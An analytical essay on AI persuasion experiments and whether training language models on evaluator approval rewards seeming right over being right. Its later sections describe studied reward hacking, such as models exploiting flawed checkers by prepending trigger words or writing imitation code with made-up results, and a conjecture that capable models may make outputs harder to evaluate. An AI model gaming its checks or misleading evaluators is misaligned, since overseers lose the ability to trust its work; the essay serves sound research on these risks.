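# Does AI persuasion research show that seeming right is becoming cheaper than being right?

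## The claim and the persuasion experiments behind it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Post-training is any training after that, and it shapes how the model behaves, including whether it follows instructions, what tone it takes, and when it declines a request. Much of post-training relies on approval, meaning a positive verdict on the model's output from an evaluator, which can be a person or another model. The verdict depends on what the evaluator can notice, so a model can win approval by being right or by seeming right.

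In 2025 and 2026 researchers published several large experiments on how well language models change people's minds. One possible reading of the results is that seeming right is becoming cheaper than being right. If so, approval will become a worse guide to correctness as models improve, and developers who train on approval will get more and more output that only looks good. But this reading goes well beyond what the experiments measured, and it depends on several premises that could each be false.

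### How approval enters training

The process starts with ratings. A developer collects prompts, has the model write two or more answers to each, and asks evaluators to score the answers or to pick the better one. Such verdicts are slow and expensive to gather, so the developer then trains a reward model, a second model that learns to predict them. When the evaluators choose between pairs of answers, a common method gives each answer a numerical score *r* and sets the probability that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B at

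P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the evaluators' actual choices as closely as possible. The first model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them in place of the evaluators, and an optimization algorithm changes the first model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring answers more likely.

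The formula has no term for correctness, which affects the score only to the extent that evaluators recognize it. Suppose an evaluator has ten minutes to judge a 300-line computer program with a hidden bug. The model can raise its score by fixing the bug or, perhaps by just as much, by leaving it in place and adding tidy comments and a confident explanation. Approval is earned if the output is correct and faked if the output is wrong but looks right. "Faked" doesn't imply intent to deceive. A wrong answer happened to please the evaluators and scored highly, so training made similar answers more common. The reward model won't correct this problem, because the only information about quality it is trained on is the same verdicts.

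For some mathematics and programming tasks, software can check the answer directly, so developers do not need an evaluator. The concern applies to the remaining tasks, which have no automatic check or one that covers only part of what matters.

### From persuasion to approval in six steps

Persuasion experiments measure how a model's output affects the people who read it, and what makes the effect larger. The largest of these experiments, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), had 19 language models try to change British adults' minds on political issues. According to the University of Oxford's summary for general readers, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, model size had only a modest effect on persuasiveness, targeted post-training and prompting mattered more,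 and more persuasive models tended to be less accurate.

From these findings one can build the following argument:

1. Making a model larger adds little to its persuasiveness.
2. Cheap post-training adds more.
3. The gains come through many factual claims, at a cost in accuracy.
4. So convincing output is becoming cheaper than correct output.
5. What holds for people's political attitudes also holds for evaluators' verdicts.
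6. So training on approval will increasingly reward faking.

The first two steps matter more than they may seem to. Developers pay for larger models to get more general ability. If persuasiveness came mainly from size, it would increase along with a model's other abilities, including its ability to get things right. If a modest amount of extra training can raise persuasiveness separately, a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Step 3 provides evidence that this happens, at least under the conditions of the experiments.

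Step 4 is the first step that relies on inference rather than measurement. It compares the effort needed to make a model persuasive with the effort needed to make its answers correct, and the persuasion experiments measured only the first. Both could be getting easier at the same pace, in which case the first three steps would be true and the fourth false. Step 5 extends the findings from survey participants to evaluators. Survey participants report how far they agree with a policy and have no stake in their answers, whereas evaluators judge a piece of work, often with written criteria and some opportunity to check it. Step 6 depends on both inferences, and its word "increasingly" requires evidence of a trend, which a single set of experiments cannot easily provide.

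The researchers who ran the experiments do not draw this conclusion. The *Science* study examined whether larger models are more persuasive, how much targeted post-training adds, and which strategies make persuasion succeed. These questions correspond closely to the first three steps, but Hackenburg and colleagues had a political motive for asking them. They wanted to know whether owners of the largest models would gain an advantage over everyone else, and whether a small model that runs on a laptop could become an effective propagandist. They suggest that optimizing for persuasion may make models somewhat less truthful, but their concern is harm to public debate, and they do not discuss evaluators who approve a model's work during training.

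A paper from June 2026, since revised, comes somewhat closer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other human persuaders. Their introduction lists several dangers, including that AI systems with misaligned objectives could influence "the judgments of the humans tasked with auditing them". This worry is related, but it concerns a system that already has the wrong aims and uses persuasion to get past its overseers. The six-step argument requires no aims, only a training process that reinforces whatever evaluators happen to like. Hackenburg and colleagues also treat training as part of the remedy, arguing in the discussion that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy it, through training, prompting and oversight.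 If the six-step argument is right, one common kind of training would itself be a source of the problem.

### How the *Science* study worked

The study's three online experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. They recruited adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. The total of 76,977 participants across the three experiments represents 42,357 different people, many of whom took part more than once.

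| Experiment | Participants | Models | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,560 | 13 models, from Qwen1.5-0.5B to GPT-4o | Model size; conversation against a single written message |
| 2 | 27,605 | Llama-3.1-8B and 405B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | Post-training for persuasion against none |
| 3 | 19,812 | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | Different developers' models and versions, with and without a reward model |

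Each experiment followed the same basic procedure. After a short writing test to screen out careless respondents, software randomly assigned each participant one of 707 political positions. Ten came from opinion polls by the firm YouGov. The researchers compiled the other 697 by combining topics from YouGov's website with positions generated by GPT-4o, then edited the list by hand. One position was that the police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public spaces. Another was that the country should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive.

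The participant answered three questions about the position on a scale from 0 to 100: whether she supported it, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse), and whether it would have good consequences. She also explained her view in writing. She then had a text conversation of 2 to 10 turns with a model and answered the same three questions again. Participants could leave after the second turn and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes on average.

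The researchers told the model to win the participant over to the position, or to strengthen her agreement if she already held it, without revealing this goal. In most conditions they also assigned the model one of eight strategies at random. The information strategy called for facts, evidence and research findings. Others relied on personal stories, the participant's moral values, what other people think, or listening at length before arguing. One let the model mix methods, and one told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The researchers also randomized whether the model received information about the participant, such as her initial view and her reasons for it.

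A control group had no persuasive conversation. Most of its members chatted with a model about a harmless subject, such as dogs or smartphones, while some in the first experiment read a short non-political text instead. The main outcome, the persuasion effect, is

persuasion effect = average agreement after a persuasive conversation − average agreement in the control group

in percentage points on the 0–100 scale. If the first group averaged 58 and the control group 50, the effect would be 8 points. The control group is needed because people's answers may drift when a survey repeats a question, whether or not anyone has argued with them. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, and the analysis also adjusts for each participant's initial agreement, which makes the estimate more precise. The figure is an average over people. An effect of 8 points could mean that everyone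 moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80.

Models of different sizes usually differ in their post-training as well, so randomization alone does not isolate the effect of size. The researchers therefore took ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and gave them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. They measured size by effective compute, the estimated number of operations used to pre-train a model. This ranged from about 7 × 10²¹ operations for the smallest model in the study, which has half a billion parameters, to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ for the largest, Grok-3. Such figures are rough for commercial models. For example, the study's main table lists GPT-4o at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while a table in the supplement lists a number four times as high.

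The second and third experiments added post-training aimed at persuasion. One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learned to imitate 9,270 conversations from the first experiment that had moved people further than their initial views, the issue and their personal characteristics would predict. The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would be. At every turn the persuading model drafted 12 replies (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

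This part of the study most resembles training on approval, but the resemblance is partial. The reward model mainly learned to predict changes of opinion, though to prevent overfitting it also learned to predict whether participants had given a message a thumbs-up and how they rated the strength of the arguments. More importantly, the reward model only picked the best of a dozen drafts and never changed the weights of the model that wrote them. Training on approval updates those weights over many rounds to produce higher-scoring drafts, so the experiment applied a weaker form of pressure.

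The persuasion effect does not measure truth, since a participant who moves 10 points toward a political position has not become more or less correct. The study instead measures the accuracy of the individual claims the models made. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the models' 668,823 messages, leaving out common knowledge. A second version of GPT-4o, with web search, then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The study defines information density as the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and claim accuracy as the share of those claims that score above 50.

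Since a model did the checking, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to review 198 of the messages independently. The professionals' averaged judgments correlated with the model's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These correlations are high, but a checker that marked every claim 10 points too harshly would still correlate perfectly, so they support comparisons between models better than any absolute error rate. The researchers also chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than it would be with typical messages, most of which are closer together in accuracy. All 198 messages came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the validation did not test whether the checker is equally reliable on models that make several times as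 many claims per conversation.

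## What it would mean for convincing answers to be cheaper than correct ones

Step 4 of the argument, that convincing output is becoming cheaper than correct output, is too vague to test because it compares two costs without specifying what a model in training gains from either kind of output. Some simple algebra makes the comparison precise. The algebra follows from the definitions and does not come from the persuasion papers.

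Let *p* be the share of a model's outputs that are correct, *a* the share of correct outputs that evaluators approve, and *b* the false-approval rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that they approve. Overall approval is then

A = p·a + (1 − p)·b

where p·a is earned approval and (1 − p)·b is faked approval. If all three quantities change a little, approval changes by about

ΔA ≈ (a − b)·Δp + p·Δa + (1 − p)·Δb

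The exact expression has one more term, Δp·(Δa − Δb), which is negligible for small changes. So a model can gain approval by being right more often, by presenting its correct work better, or by getting evaluators to approve more of its wrong work. Replacing a wrong output with a correct one adds only a − b approvals on average, because some wrong outputs would have been approved anyway.

For the same cost, faking approval gains more than earning it when (1 − *p*)·Δ*b* exceeds (*a* − *b*)·Δ*p*. This happens when one point of *p* costs more than (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *p*) times as much as one point of *b*. The table gives three cases in which evaluators approve 80 percent of correct outputs (*a* = 0.8).

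| Share correct (p) | False-approval rate (b) | Approval gained by raising p by 0.1 | Approval gained by raising b by 0.1 | Faking pays better if correctness costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 times as much |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4 times as much |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 times as much |

A model that is right nine times out of ten gains little from faking because it has few wrong outputs to disguise. In this example, faking can cost as little as a quarter as much as correctness and still be the worse investment, so step 4 could be true and step 6 false. In the last row, by contrast, evaluators already approve 70 percent of wrong outputs. A model then gains little by replacing those outputs with correct ones, and faking is the better investment even if correctness costs only a quarter as much.

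The middle row is only partly reassuring, because *p* refers to the tasks a model trains on, and developers have reason to keep those hard. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automated checking, note that at least one common training algorithm discards any group of attempts that all receive the same score, because the model can't learn anything from it. This removes problems the model reliably solves, so *p* on the remaining ones may stay well below 0.9 however capable the model becomes.

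### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The quantity a − b also appears in research on training with unreliable checkers. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) write a model's expected reward in the same form as the approval formula. They derive that how strongly training favors correct answers depends on a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. If the index is positive, training should eliminate wrong answers. At zero, accuracy should drift, and below zero, wrong answers should become more common until they dominate. To test this, they corrupted the rewards of a small model that was learning to write Python programs. Its accuracy on new problems rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative.

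This result sounds more encouraging than the last row of the table because their analysis assumes that errors occur at random, whatever the model writes. Under that assumption, any positive value of a − b is enough, and unreliable checking delays a model without changing where it ends up. A model can't attract more random errors, so Δb is zero however much effort it puts into faking.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add decimal numbers, using checkers with deliberate flaws that a model could learn to exploit. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Its false-approval rate climbed to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps. Almost every attempt then earned full reward, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with an accurate checker. Other checkers accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When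 the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept its correct reasoning and put the word in front. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy leveled off at 64.3 percent in this case, against 85.6 percent with an accurate checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent because the model learned to write imitation Python code followed by a made-up result. That habit raised *b* and nearly eliminated *p*. One change to a model can move all three terms in the formula, even though the formula treats them as separate.

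The false-approval rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, and Egashira and colleagues found that a model could collapse even when that rate was very low. The outcome depended on whether the model could find the flaw and use it. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion in their survey, which also includes a counterexample, a study in which weak programming tests kept passing some wrong programs, but the share of false approvals did not grow over 800 training steps and accuracy on new problems did not suffer. The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics, and the survey largely leaves out training on human ratings.

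Even a high measured false-approval rate is therefore not enough for step 4. The rate determines how much a model gains by being right, but step 4 also depends on how easily training can raise the rate.

### Level, currency and cause

"Convincing answers are cheaper" can mean that they cost less than correct ones today or that their relative cost is falling. The first claim is plausible and old, and economists and computer scientists who model how people respond to automated decisions often assume it. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) adopts "the common assumption that cheating is cheaper than improvement". A related model, *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), lets the relative cost and effectiveness of the two actions vary and finds that they determine which pattern of improving and manipulating emerges. Neither paper reports a trend over time. Suppose one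 extra point of correctness costs $1,000 this year and one extra point of false approval costs $100, and that next year the prices are $100 and $50. Faking is cheaper in both years, but its advantage shrinks from tenfold to twofold. Step 6 requires the advantage to grow, or at least to grow relative to the break-even ratio in the table, but correct answers may have been getting cheaper too.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a cost. Hackenburg and colleagues made models more persuasive with pre-training compute, post-training data, and extra work on each answer, and these are hard to add up. Pre-training improves many abilities at once, so no specific share of its cost can be assigned to persuasion. The conversations used to train the reward model were a one-time expense, but every new conversation requires new drafts for it to select from, on average 84 to produce seven messages.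 A developer could try to get correct answers the same way, by generating a dozen and keeping the best, but would need a way to recognize the correct one. Changes of opinion are easy to measure, but correctness is not when a task has no automatic check, and this is probably the best reason to expect the two costs to differ.

Training on approval involves yet another cost, and I suspect it is the one that decides the matter.

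Training can reinforce a trick only after the model stumbles on it while producing ordinary answers. In the experiments with trigger words, as Gupta and Joshi summarize them, the damage tracked how often the model already used the word multiplied by how much extra reward the word brought. The model did not exploit a word that fooled the checker only half the time. On this measure, a trick that already appears in one answer out of ten is very easy to reinforce, while one that never appears can't be reinforced at all. Counting conversations or drafts doesn't measure how easily a model picks up a trick, so even a precise cost for political persuasion would not translate directly into a cost for faked approval.

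Clear writing and a confident tone probably help correct and wrong answers alike. If they raise *a* and *b* by 0.1 each, approval rises by 0.1 whatever the value of *p*, and *a* − *b* stays the same. Competence therefore doesn't reduce the reward for being persuasive in general, but it does change how much of the added approval goes to correct work, from half at *p* = 0.5 to nine tenths at *p* = 0.9. Step 4 holds only if persuasiveness helps wrong answers in particular, or is so much easier to achieve than correctness that training neglects correctness. The persuasion effect in the *Science* study can't separate these cases because it doesn't measure truth.

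The loss of accuracy that came with persuasiveness in the *Science* study might be a cause of the persuasion or only a side effect. False claims may persuade better than true ones, since invented evidence can be made as striking as needed. If so, correcting the errors would make the model less persuasive, and if one treats each claim as an output, *b* is larger than *a*, which is the region in which Rad and colleagues' model unlearns correct answers. Alternatively, people may respond to the number of claims, and a model that makes more of them gets more of them wrong. Correcting the errors would then leave the persuasion intact. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying the accuracy of the claims while holding their number and style fixed.

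### An older theory of divided effort

The concern that people will work toward a measure at the expense of its purpose is much older than language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave it a mathematical form. An employer (the principal) wants a worker (the agent) to do several things but can measure only some of them. In a simple version the worker spends effort t₁ on a measured task and t₂ on an unmeasured one, and receives a fixed wage β plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. The value of the job to the worker is

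α·t₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½·r·α²·σ²

where C is the personal cost of effort, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the amount of noise in the measurement. Cost depends only on total effort, so an hour on either task is equally tiring. But an hour on the measured task earns a bonus and an hour on the other earns nothing. Any positive bonus therefore pulls all of the worker's effort to the measured task.

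Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected this to make teachers neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract (among those linear in measured performance) pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and that the two tasks compete for effort. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the case for rewarding test scores becomes stronger.

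So far this has mostly been about neglect, and faking is a little different. A teacher who drills her class for the test is still teaching something. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her students, and they note that their framework can accommodate manipulation of the measure itself. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) focuses on the choice between real effort and manipulation. In its example, a student can study, which raises both her exam and homework scores, or she can cheat on the exam and copy the homework, each of which raises only one. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 units to each score, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 units to one of them. Dishonesty then raises either score faster. But to match one hour of studying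 on both scores, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. With the right weights on exam and homework, a teacher can get her to spend all her time studying. If dishonesty added 5 units an hour, matching an hour of studying would take only 48 minutes, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could make her rely on studying alone.

This is a serious qualification to step 4. A fake may take less effort than a correct answer to pass each check on its own but more to pass them all, because a correct answer passes many checks at once, while a fake may need a separate trick for each. Having many checks protects less if one trick, such as a confident tone, works on all of them.

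Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI training. They divide an AI model's finite resources among dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers, and argue that the AI model will underinvest in the rest. They write that "formatting is cheap; factual accuracy is expensive" as an illustration, without measuring either. Their ranking of which dimensions suffer most assumes that every dimension takes the same resources to improve, so it leaves out the difference described in step 4. They acknowledge that underinvestment is milder when covered and uncovered dimensions improve together, as when better reasoning makes an answer both more coherent and more accurate. The part of their paper closest to step 6 is a conjecture that above some level of capability, a model will start using resources to make its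 outputs harder to evaluate, because the marginal benefit of doing so will exceed the marginal cost. They give a partial argument for this conjecture and say they have not proved it.

The analogy with employment is limited. Unlike a worker, a model in training doesn't get tired, dislike risk, or decide how to spend the day in light of a contract. The optimization algorithm changes the model itself, and a change that makes it more convincing need not use up anything that would have made it more correct. The fixed wage has no exact counterpart in training, although one could read it as advice to put less weight on approval where evaluators cannot check what matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer designs the contract knowing how effort turns into measured performance, and Kleinberg and Raghavan assume the same of their evaluator. Perhaps the largest difference is that a developer who trains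 on approval usually doesn't know *b*, because finding it out requires knowing which approved outputs are wrong. Researchers can estimate it only on tasks whose answers they already have, and those may not be the tasks on which evaluators are easiest to fool.

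## How much model size and post-training add to persuasiveness

The first two steps of the argument are that making a model larger adds little to its persuasiveness and that cheap post-training adds more. Comparing these effects requires a common scale. Researchers have measured the effect of size on written messages and on conversations, and the conversation experiments also allow a comparison with post-training.

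### Size and single messages

For *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues, such as affirmative action and health care for veterans. In April and May 2024, they randomly assigned 25,982 adults in the United States to read a model's message, a human researcher's message, or nothing, and asked how much they agreed with the policy. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the study in 2025 under a different title.

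As in the *Science* study, the researchers gave every open-weight base model the same post-training, in this case on instruction-following examples. They also included two commercial models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, whose developers keep their sizes secret. The researchers assumed that each had 300 billion parameters (another name for a model's weights), and got similar results when they assumed a trillion instead.

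The estimated effect of a message, in percentage points, was roughly

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 · ln(N / 37.9 billion)

where N is the number of parameters and 37.9 billion is the average in the sample. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so a tenfold increase in parameters adds 2.9 points. It adds the same 2.9 points between 1 and 10 billion parameters as between 100 billion and a trillion. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this pattern as "sharply diminishing returns", which could suggest that the gains die out. On a logarithmic curve they don't. Each tenfold increase brings an equal gain, and only the gain per added parameter shrinks, because going from 100 billion to a trillion takes 100 times as many new parameters as going from 1 to 10 billion. A developer that multiplied the size of its models by the same factor every two years would get the same gain every two years.

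A difference of 2.9 points is half the effect of an average message, but Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. They support this with direct comparisons. For example, neither commercial model reliably beat Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The curve predicts a gap of nearly 5 points between 7 billion and 300 billion parameters, so either the small model was more persuasive than its size suggests or the commercial ones were less persuasive. Size therefore only roughly predicts how persuasive a particular model will be.

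The researchers also tried to find out why larger models persuaded better. They scored the messages for length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language. They also scored each message from 0 to 3 for "task completion", meaning whether it was coherent, stayed on the assigned issue and argued for the assigned side. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasion. Models that averaged 2 or less had no estimated effect, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. When the researchers adjusted for this score, the effect of size shrank toward zero and was no longer statistically significant. The commercial models already had perfect scores, so if this explanation is right, making models larger should add almost nothing to the persuasiveness of single messages.

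This would strongly support step 1, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. Task completion is also closely correlated with model size, and 24 models are too few to separate their effects with much confidence. The task completion score reaches its maximum once a message is coherent and on topic, so it can't measure further improvements in the arguments. Larger models might still improve in ways this score misses, and a longer exchange might give them more room to use those improvements.

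### Size in conversation

Conversation makes models more persuasive. In the *Science* study, GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further by talking with them than by showing them a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points further. To estimate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues pooled 17 models that had no special training for persuasion. Each tenfold increase in effective compute went with 1.59 more points of persuasion (95 percent interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among the open-weight models, which they had all post-trained in the same way, the increase was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). The second estimate is a better measure of the effect of size because those models differ in fewer other ways.

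These figures are based on compute and the PNAS study's on parameters, but they are roughly comparable. For the open-weight models, the *Science* study's compute figures equal six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Models from the same family usually train on similar amounts of text, so ten times the parameters means about ten times the compute. The interval around the PNAS estimate runs from 1.5 to 4.3 points per tenfold increase, which overlaps with the interval for conversations. These results give no sign that size matters more in conversation than in single messages.

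Persuasiveness also shows no clear sign of leveling off as models get larger. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted both a logarithmic curve and a flexible one, and the flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better. If size helped only by making models coherent, the gains should level off once models are large enough to hold a sensible conversation. A slight leveling off would be hard to detect with 17 models, but a sharp one should have shown up.

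Size matters a great deal over the whole range of models. The largest model with uniform post-training used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, that corresponds to nearly 7 points, which is most of the persuasion effect of a typical model in the study. Step 1 is plausible only for models that are already large. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that current leading models have an effect of 10.6 points, and that ten times the compute would add 1.59 points (15 percent) and a hundred times 3.19 points (30 percent).

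Even that estimate may be too high for commercial models. Among models that kept their developers' own post-training, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with only 0.32 more points, and the interval (−1.18 to 1.85) includes zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a larger effect (11.76 points) than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or Grok-3 (9.05), although by the study's estimates GPT-4.5 used more than five times as much compute as GPT-4o, and Grok-3 used twelve times as much.

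The result for commercial models doesn't show that size has stopped mattering. The interval extends slightly above the 1.83 points found under uniform post-training, although a direct test did find a difference between the two slopes. The estimate comes from only seven models, and most of their compute figures are outsiders' guesses. Random errors in those guesses would make the slope look flatter than it is. Effective compute also leaves out everything after pre-training, so it understates the effective size of models that gained much of their ability from later training. The result does show that differences in developers' post-training can easily hide the effect of size.

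### Why newer models don't extend the curve

The newest model in the *Science* study dates from early 2025. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the original version of the paper that compares models with champion debaters, covers more recent ones, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models' combined effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive. This looks like an increase of about 3 points in a year, from 10.6 points for the leading models of 2025.

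But the two figures come from different tests. In the *Science* study, the models argued for 707 positions using eight strategies, including some that worked poorly. In the 2026 experiments on political attitudes, every model used the strategy that had worked best before, supplying information. The debaters also chose the ten issues by voting for the ones they expected to argue most persuasively. In the PNAS study, the effect of an average model varied across issues with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the choice of issues could account for much of the difference. The 2026 conversations were also longer, with a median of 14 minutes against an average of 9 in the *Science* study.

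The paper's appendix has separate estimates for each model, but they have the same problem, and placing them on the curve would also require compute figures, which the paper doesn't include. It would be better to link the two sets of experiments through GPT-4o, which was tested in both. Comparing GPT-4o with a newer model within the 2026 experiments would keep the issues and instructions the same. The difference would still combine the effects of size and post-training, so it could show that models are becoming more persuasive, but not whether step 1 is true.

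### Selecting the most persuasive reply

In the *Science* study's second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues applied their two methods of post-training for persuasion, separately and together, to a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a large one, Llama-3.1-405B. The more successful method was the reward model, which picked the best of 12 drafts at every turn, so its whole gain came from selection. A simple formula, which is not from the paper, shows what the gain depends on. Suppose the drafts differ in how persuasive they really are, with a standard deviation of σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with real persuasiveness. If both follow a normal distribution, sending the best-scoring of *k* drafts instead of a random one gains on average

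gain = ρ · σ · m(k)

where m(*k*) is the expected highest value among *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.6 for 12 drafts, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. Going from 12 drafts to 100 therefore costs eight times as much and raises the gain by only about half. Making the drafts more varied or the reward model more accurate raises the gain in direct proportion.

For the two Llama models, selection added 2.32 points to a baseline effect of 7.3, an increase of about a third. Hackenburg and colleagues think this understates what the method can do, because they assigned each conversation one strategy and the reward model could select only among drafts that followed it. Drafts using different strategies would have varied more, which means a larger σ in the formula.

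The other method, supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations, added 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Combining it with the reward model did not help significantly more than using the reward model alone. One likely reason is that how far a person moves in a single conversation depends heavily on the person, so many successful conversations worked for reasons unrelated to what the model wrote. The reward model was also trained on noisy outcomes, but it learned from both successes and failures across tens of thousands of conversations, whereas fine-tuning only imitated the successes.

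Supervised fine-tuning was the only method in the study that changed a persuading model's weights to make it more persuasive. Training on approval also changes weights, but with a different kind of algorithm. Neither the null result from fine-tuning nor the gain from selection therefore shows whether training on approval would make a model more persuasive.

The researchers also tested whether these methods worked better with personal details. About half of the reward model's training conversations included information such as the participant's age, party and political knowledge. Across all the personalization methods they tried, personal information added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Most of what the reward model learned therefore seems to have worked on people in general.

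### Commercial models and an unexplained gain

Selection was much less effective for models that their developers had already post-trained. It changed their persuasive effect by −0.08 points in the second experiment and +0.80 in the third, for a weighted average of +0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. Differences between the models or chance probably explain most of the gap between the two experiments, because using 20 drafts instead of 12, as the third did, should raise the gain by only about 15 percent under the formula. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies (a smaller σ in the formula), which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

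The largest gain from post-training in the study seems to have come from OpenAI's work rather than the researchers'. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The two are supposedly the same size, so the difference should come from what OpenAI did after pre-training. That figure includes conversations in which the reward model selected the replies. Without the reward model, the March version scored 11.76 and the August version 8.62, a difference of 3.14 points.

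To compare these gains with the effect of model size, the table gives an estimate of how much more compute would produce the same improvement, based on the pooled estimate of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Change | Gain (points) | Effect before the change | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, two Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 | about 29-fold |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 | about 2.5-fold |
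| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 GPT-4o | 3.50 | about 8.6 | about 160-fold |

The last column is very rough. Across the interval for the effect of size, the equivalent for GPT-4o ranges from 44-fold to nearly 1,900-fold. But even 44-fold is far more than a developer would normally add between two versions of a model released seven months apart.

According to Step 2, *cheap* post-training adds more to persuasiveness than model size does. This is true for the Llama models. For commercial models, the post-training method with a known procedure added less than the pooled estimate for a tenfold increase in compute, though more than the 0.32 points estimated from commercial models alone. Only the new version of GPT-4o clearly added more than size, and outsiders don't know what it cost. It may have taken a few days of fine-tuning on a small dataset or months of work by a large team. Outsiders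 also can't tell from the comparison whether OpenAI trained for anything related to persuasion. The company might have rewarded detailed answers and made the model more persuasive as a side effect.

A developer's post-training doesn't always have this effect. In the PNAS study, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 10,000 examples from a public dataset, and the resulting model persuaded people about as well as Llama-2-7B-instruct, which Meta had extensively post-trained. That comparison used a small model and single messages, so it doesn't contradict the GPT-4o result, but it is a reason not to treat one pair of versions as typical.

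### How a small model matched GPT-4o

The *Science* study's abstract states that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, but the main text doesn't tie this number to a particular comparison. It probably describes the small Llama model alone. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues put that model's effect at about 6 points without the reward model and about 9 points with it. The other comparisons don't match, since the two Llama models improved by 32 percent on average and the GPT-4o versions differed by about 40 percent. The small Llama model's result is the best of several, and its low starting point makes the same gain in points a larger percentage.

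With the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its pre-training took 748.8 × 10²¹ operations, about one fiftieth of the estimated 38,100 × 10²¹ for GPT-4o. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, fifty times the compute should add about 2.7 points, which is close to the roughly 3 points that selection with the reward model added.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. But their comparison counts only the compute used to train the model that writes the replies. A version of GPT-4o chooses among those replies, and it has to process the conversation and score at least 12 drafts at every turn. A small model matched GPT-4o alone when this version of GPT-4o picked its replies, which is less surprising than a small model matching it unaided. Running the whole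 system on a laptop would require a small reward model that ranks drafts nearly as well, and this comparison can't show whether one exists.

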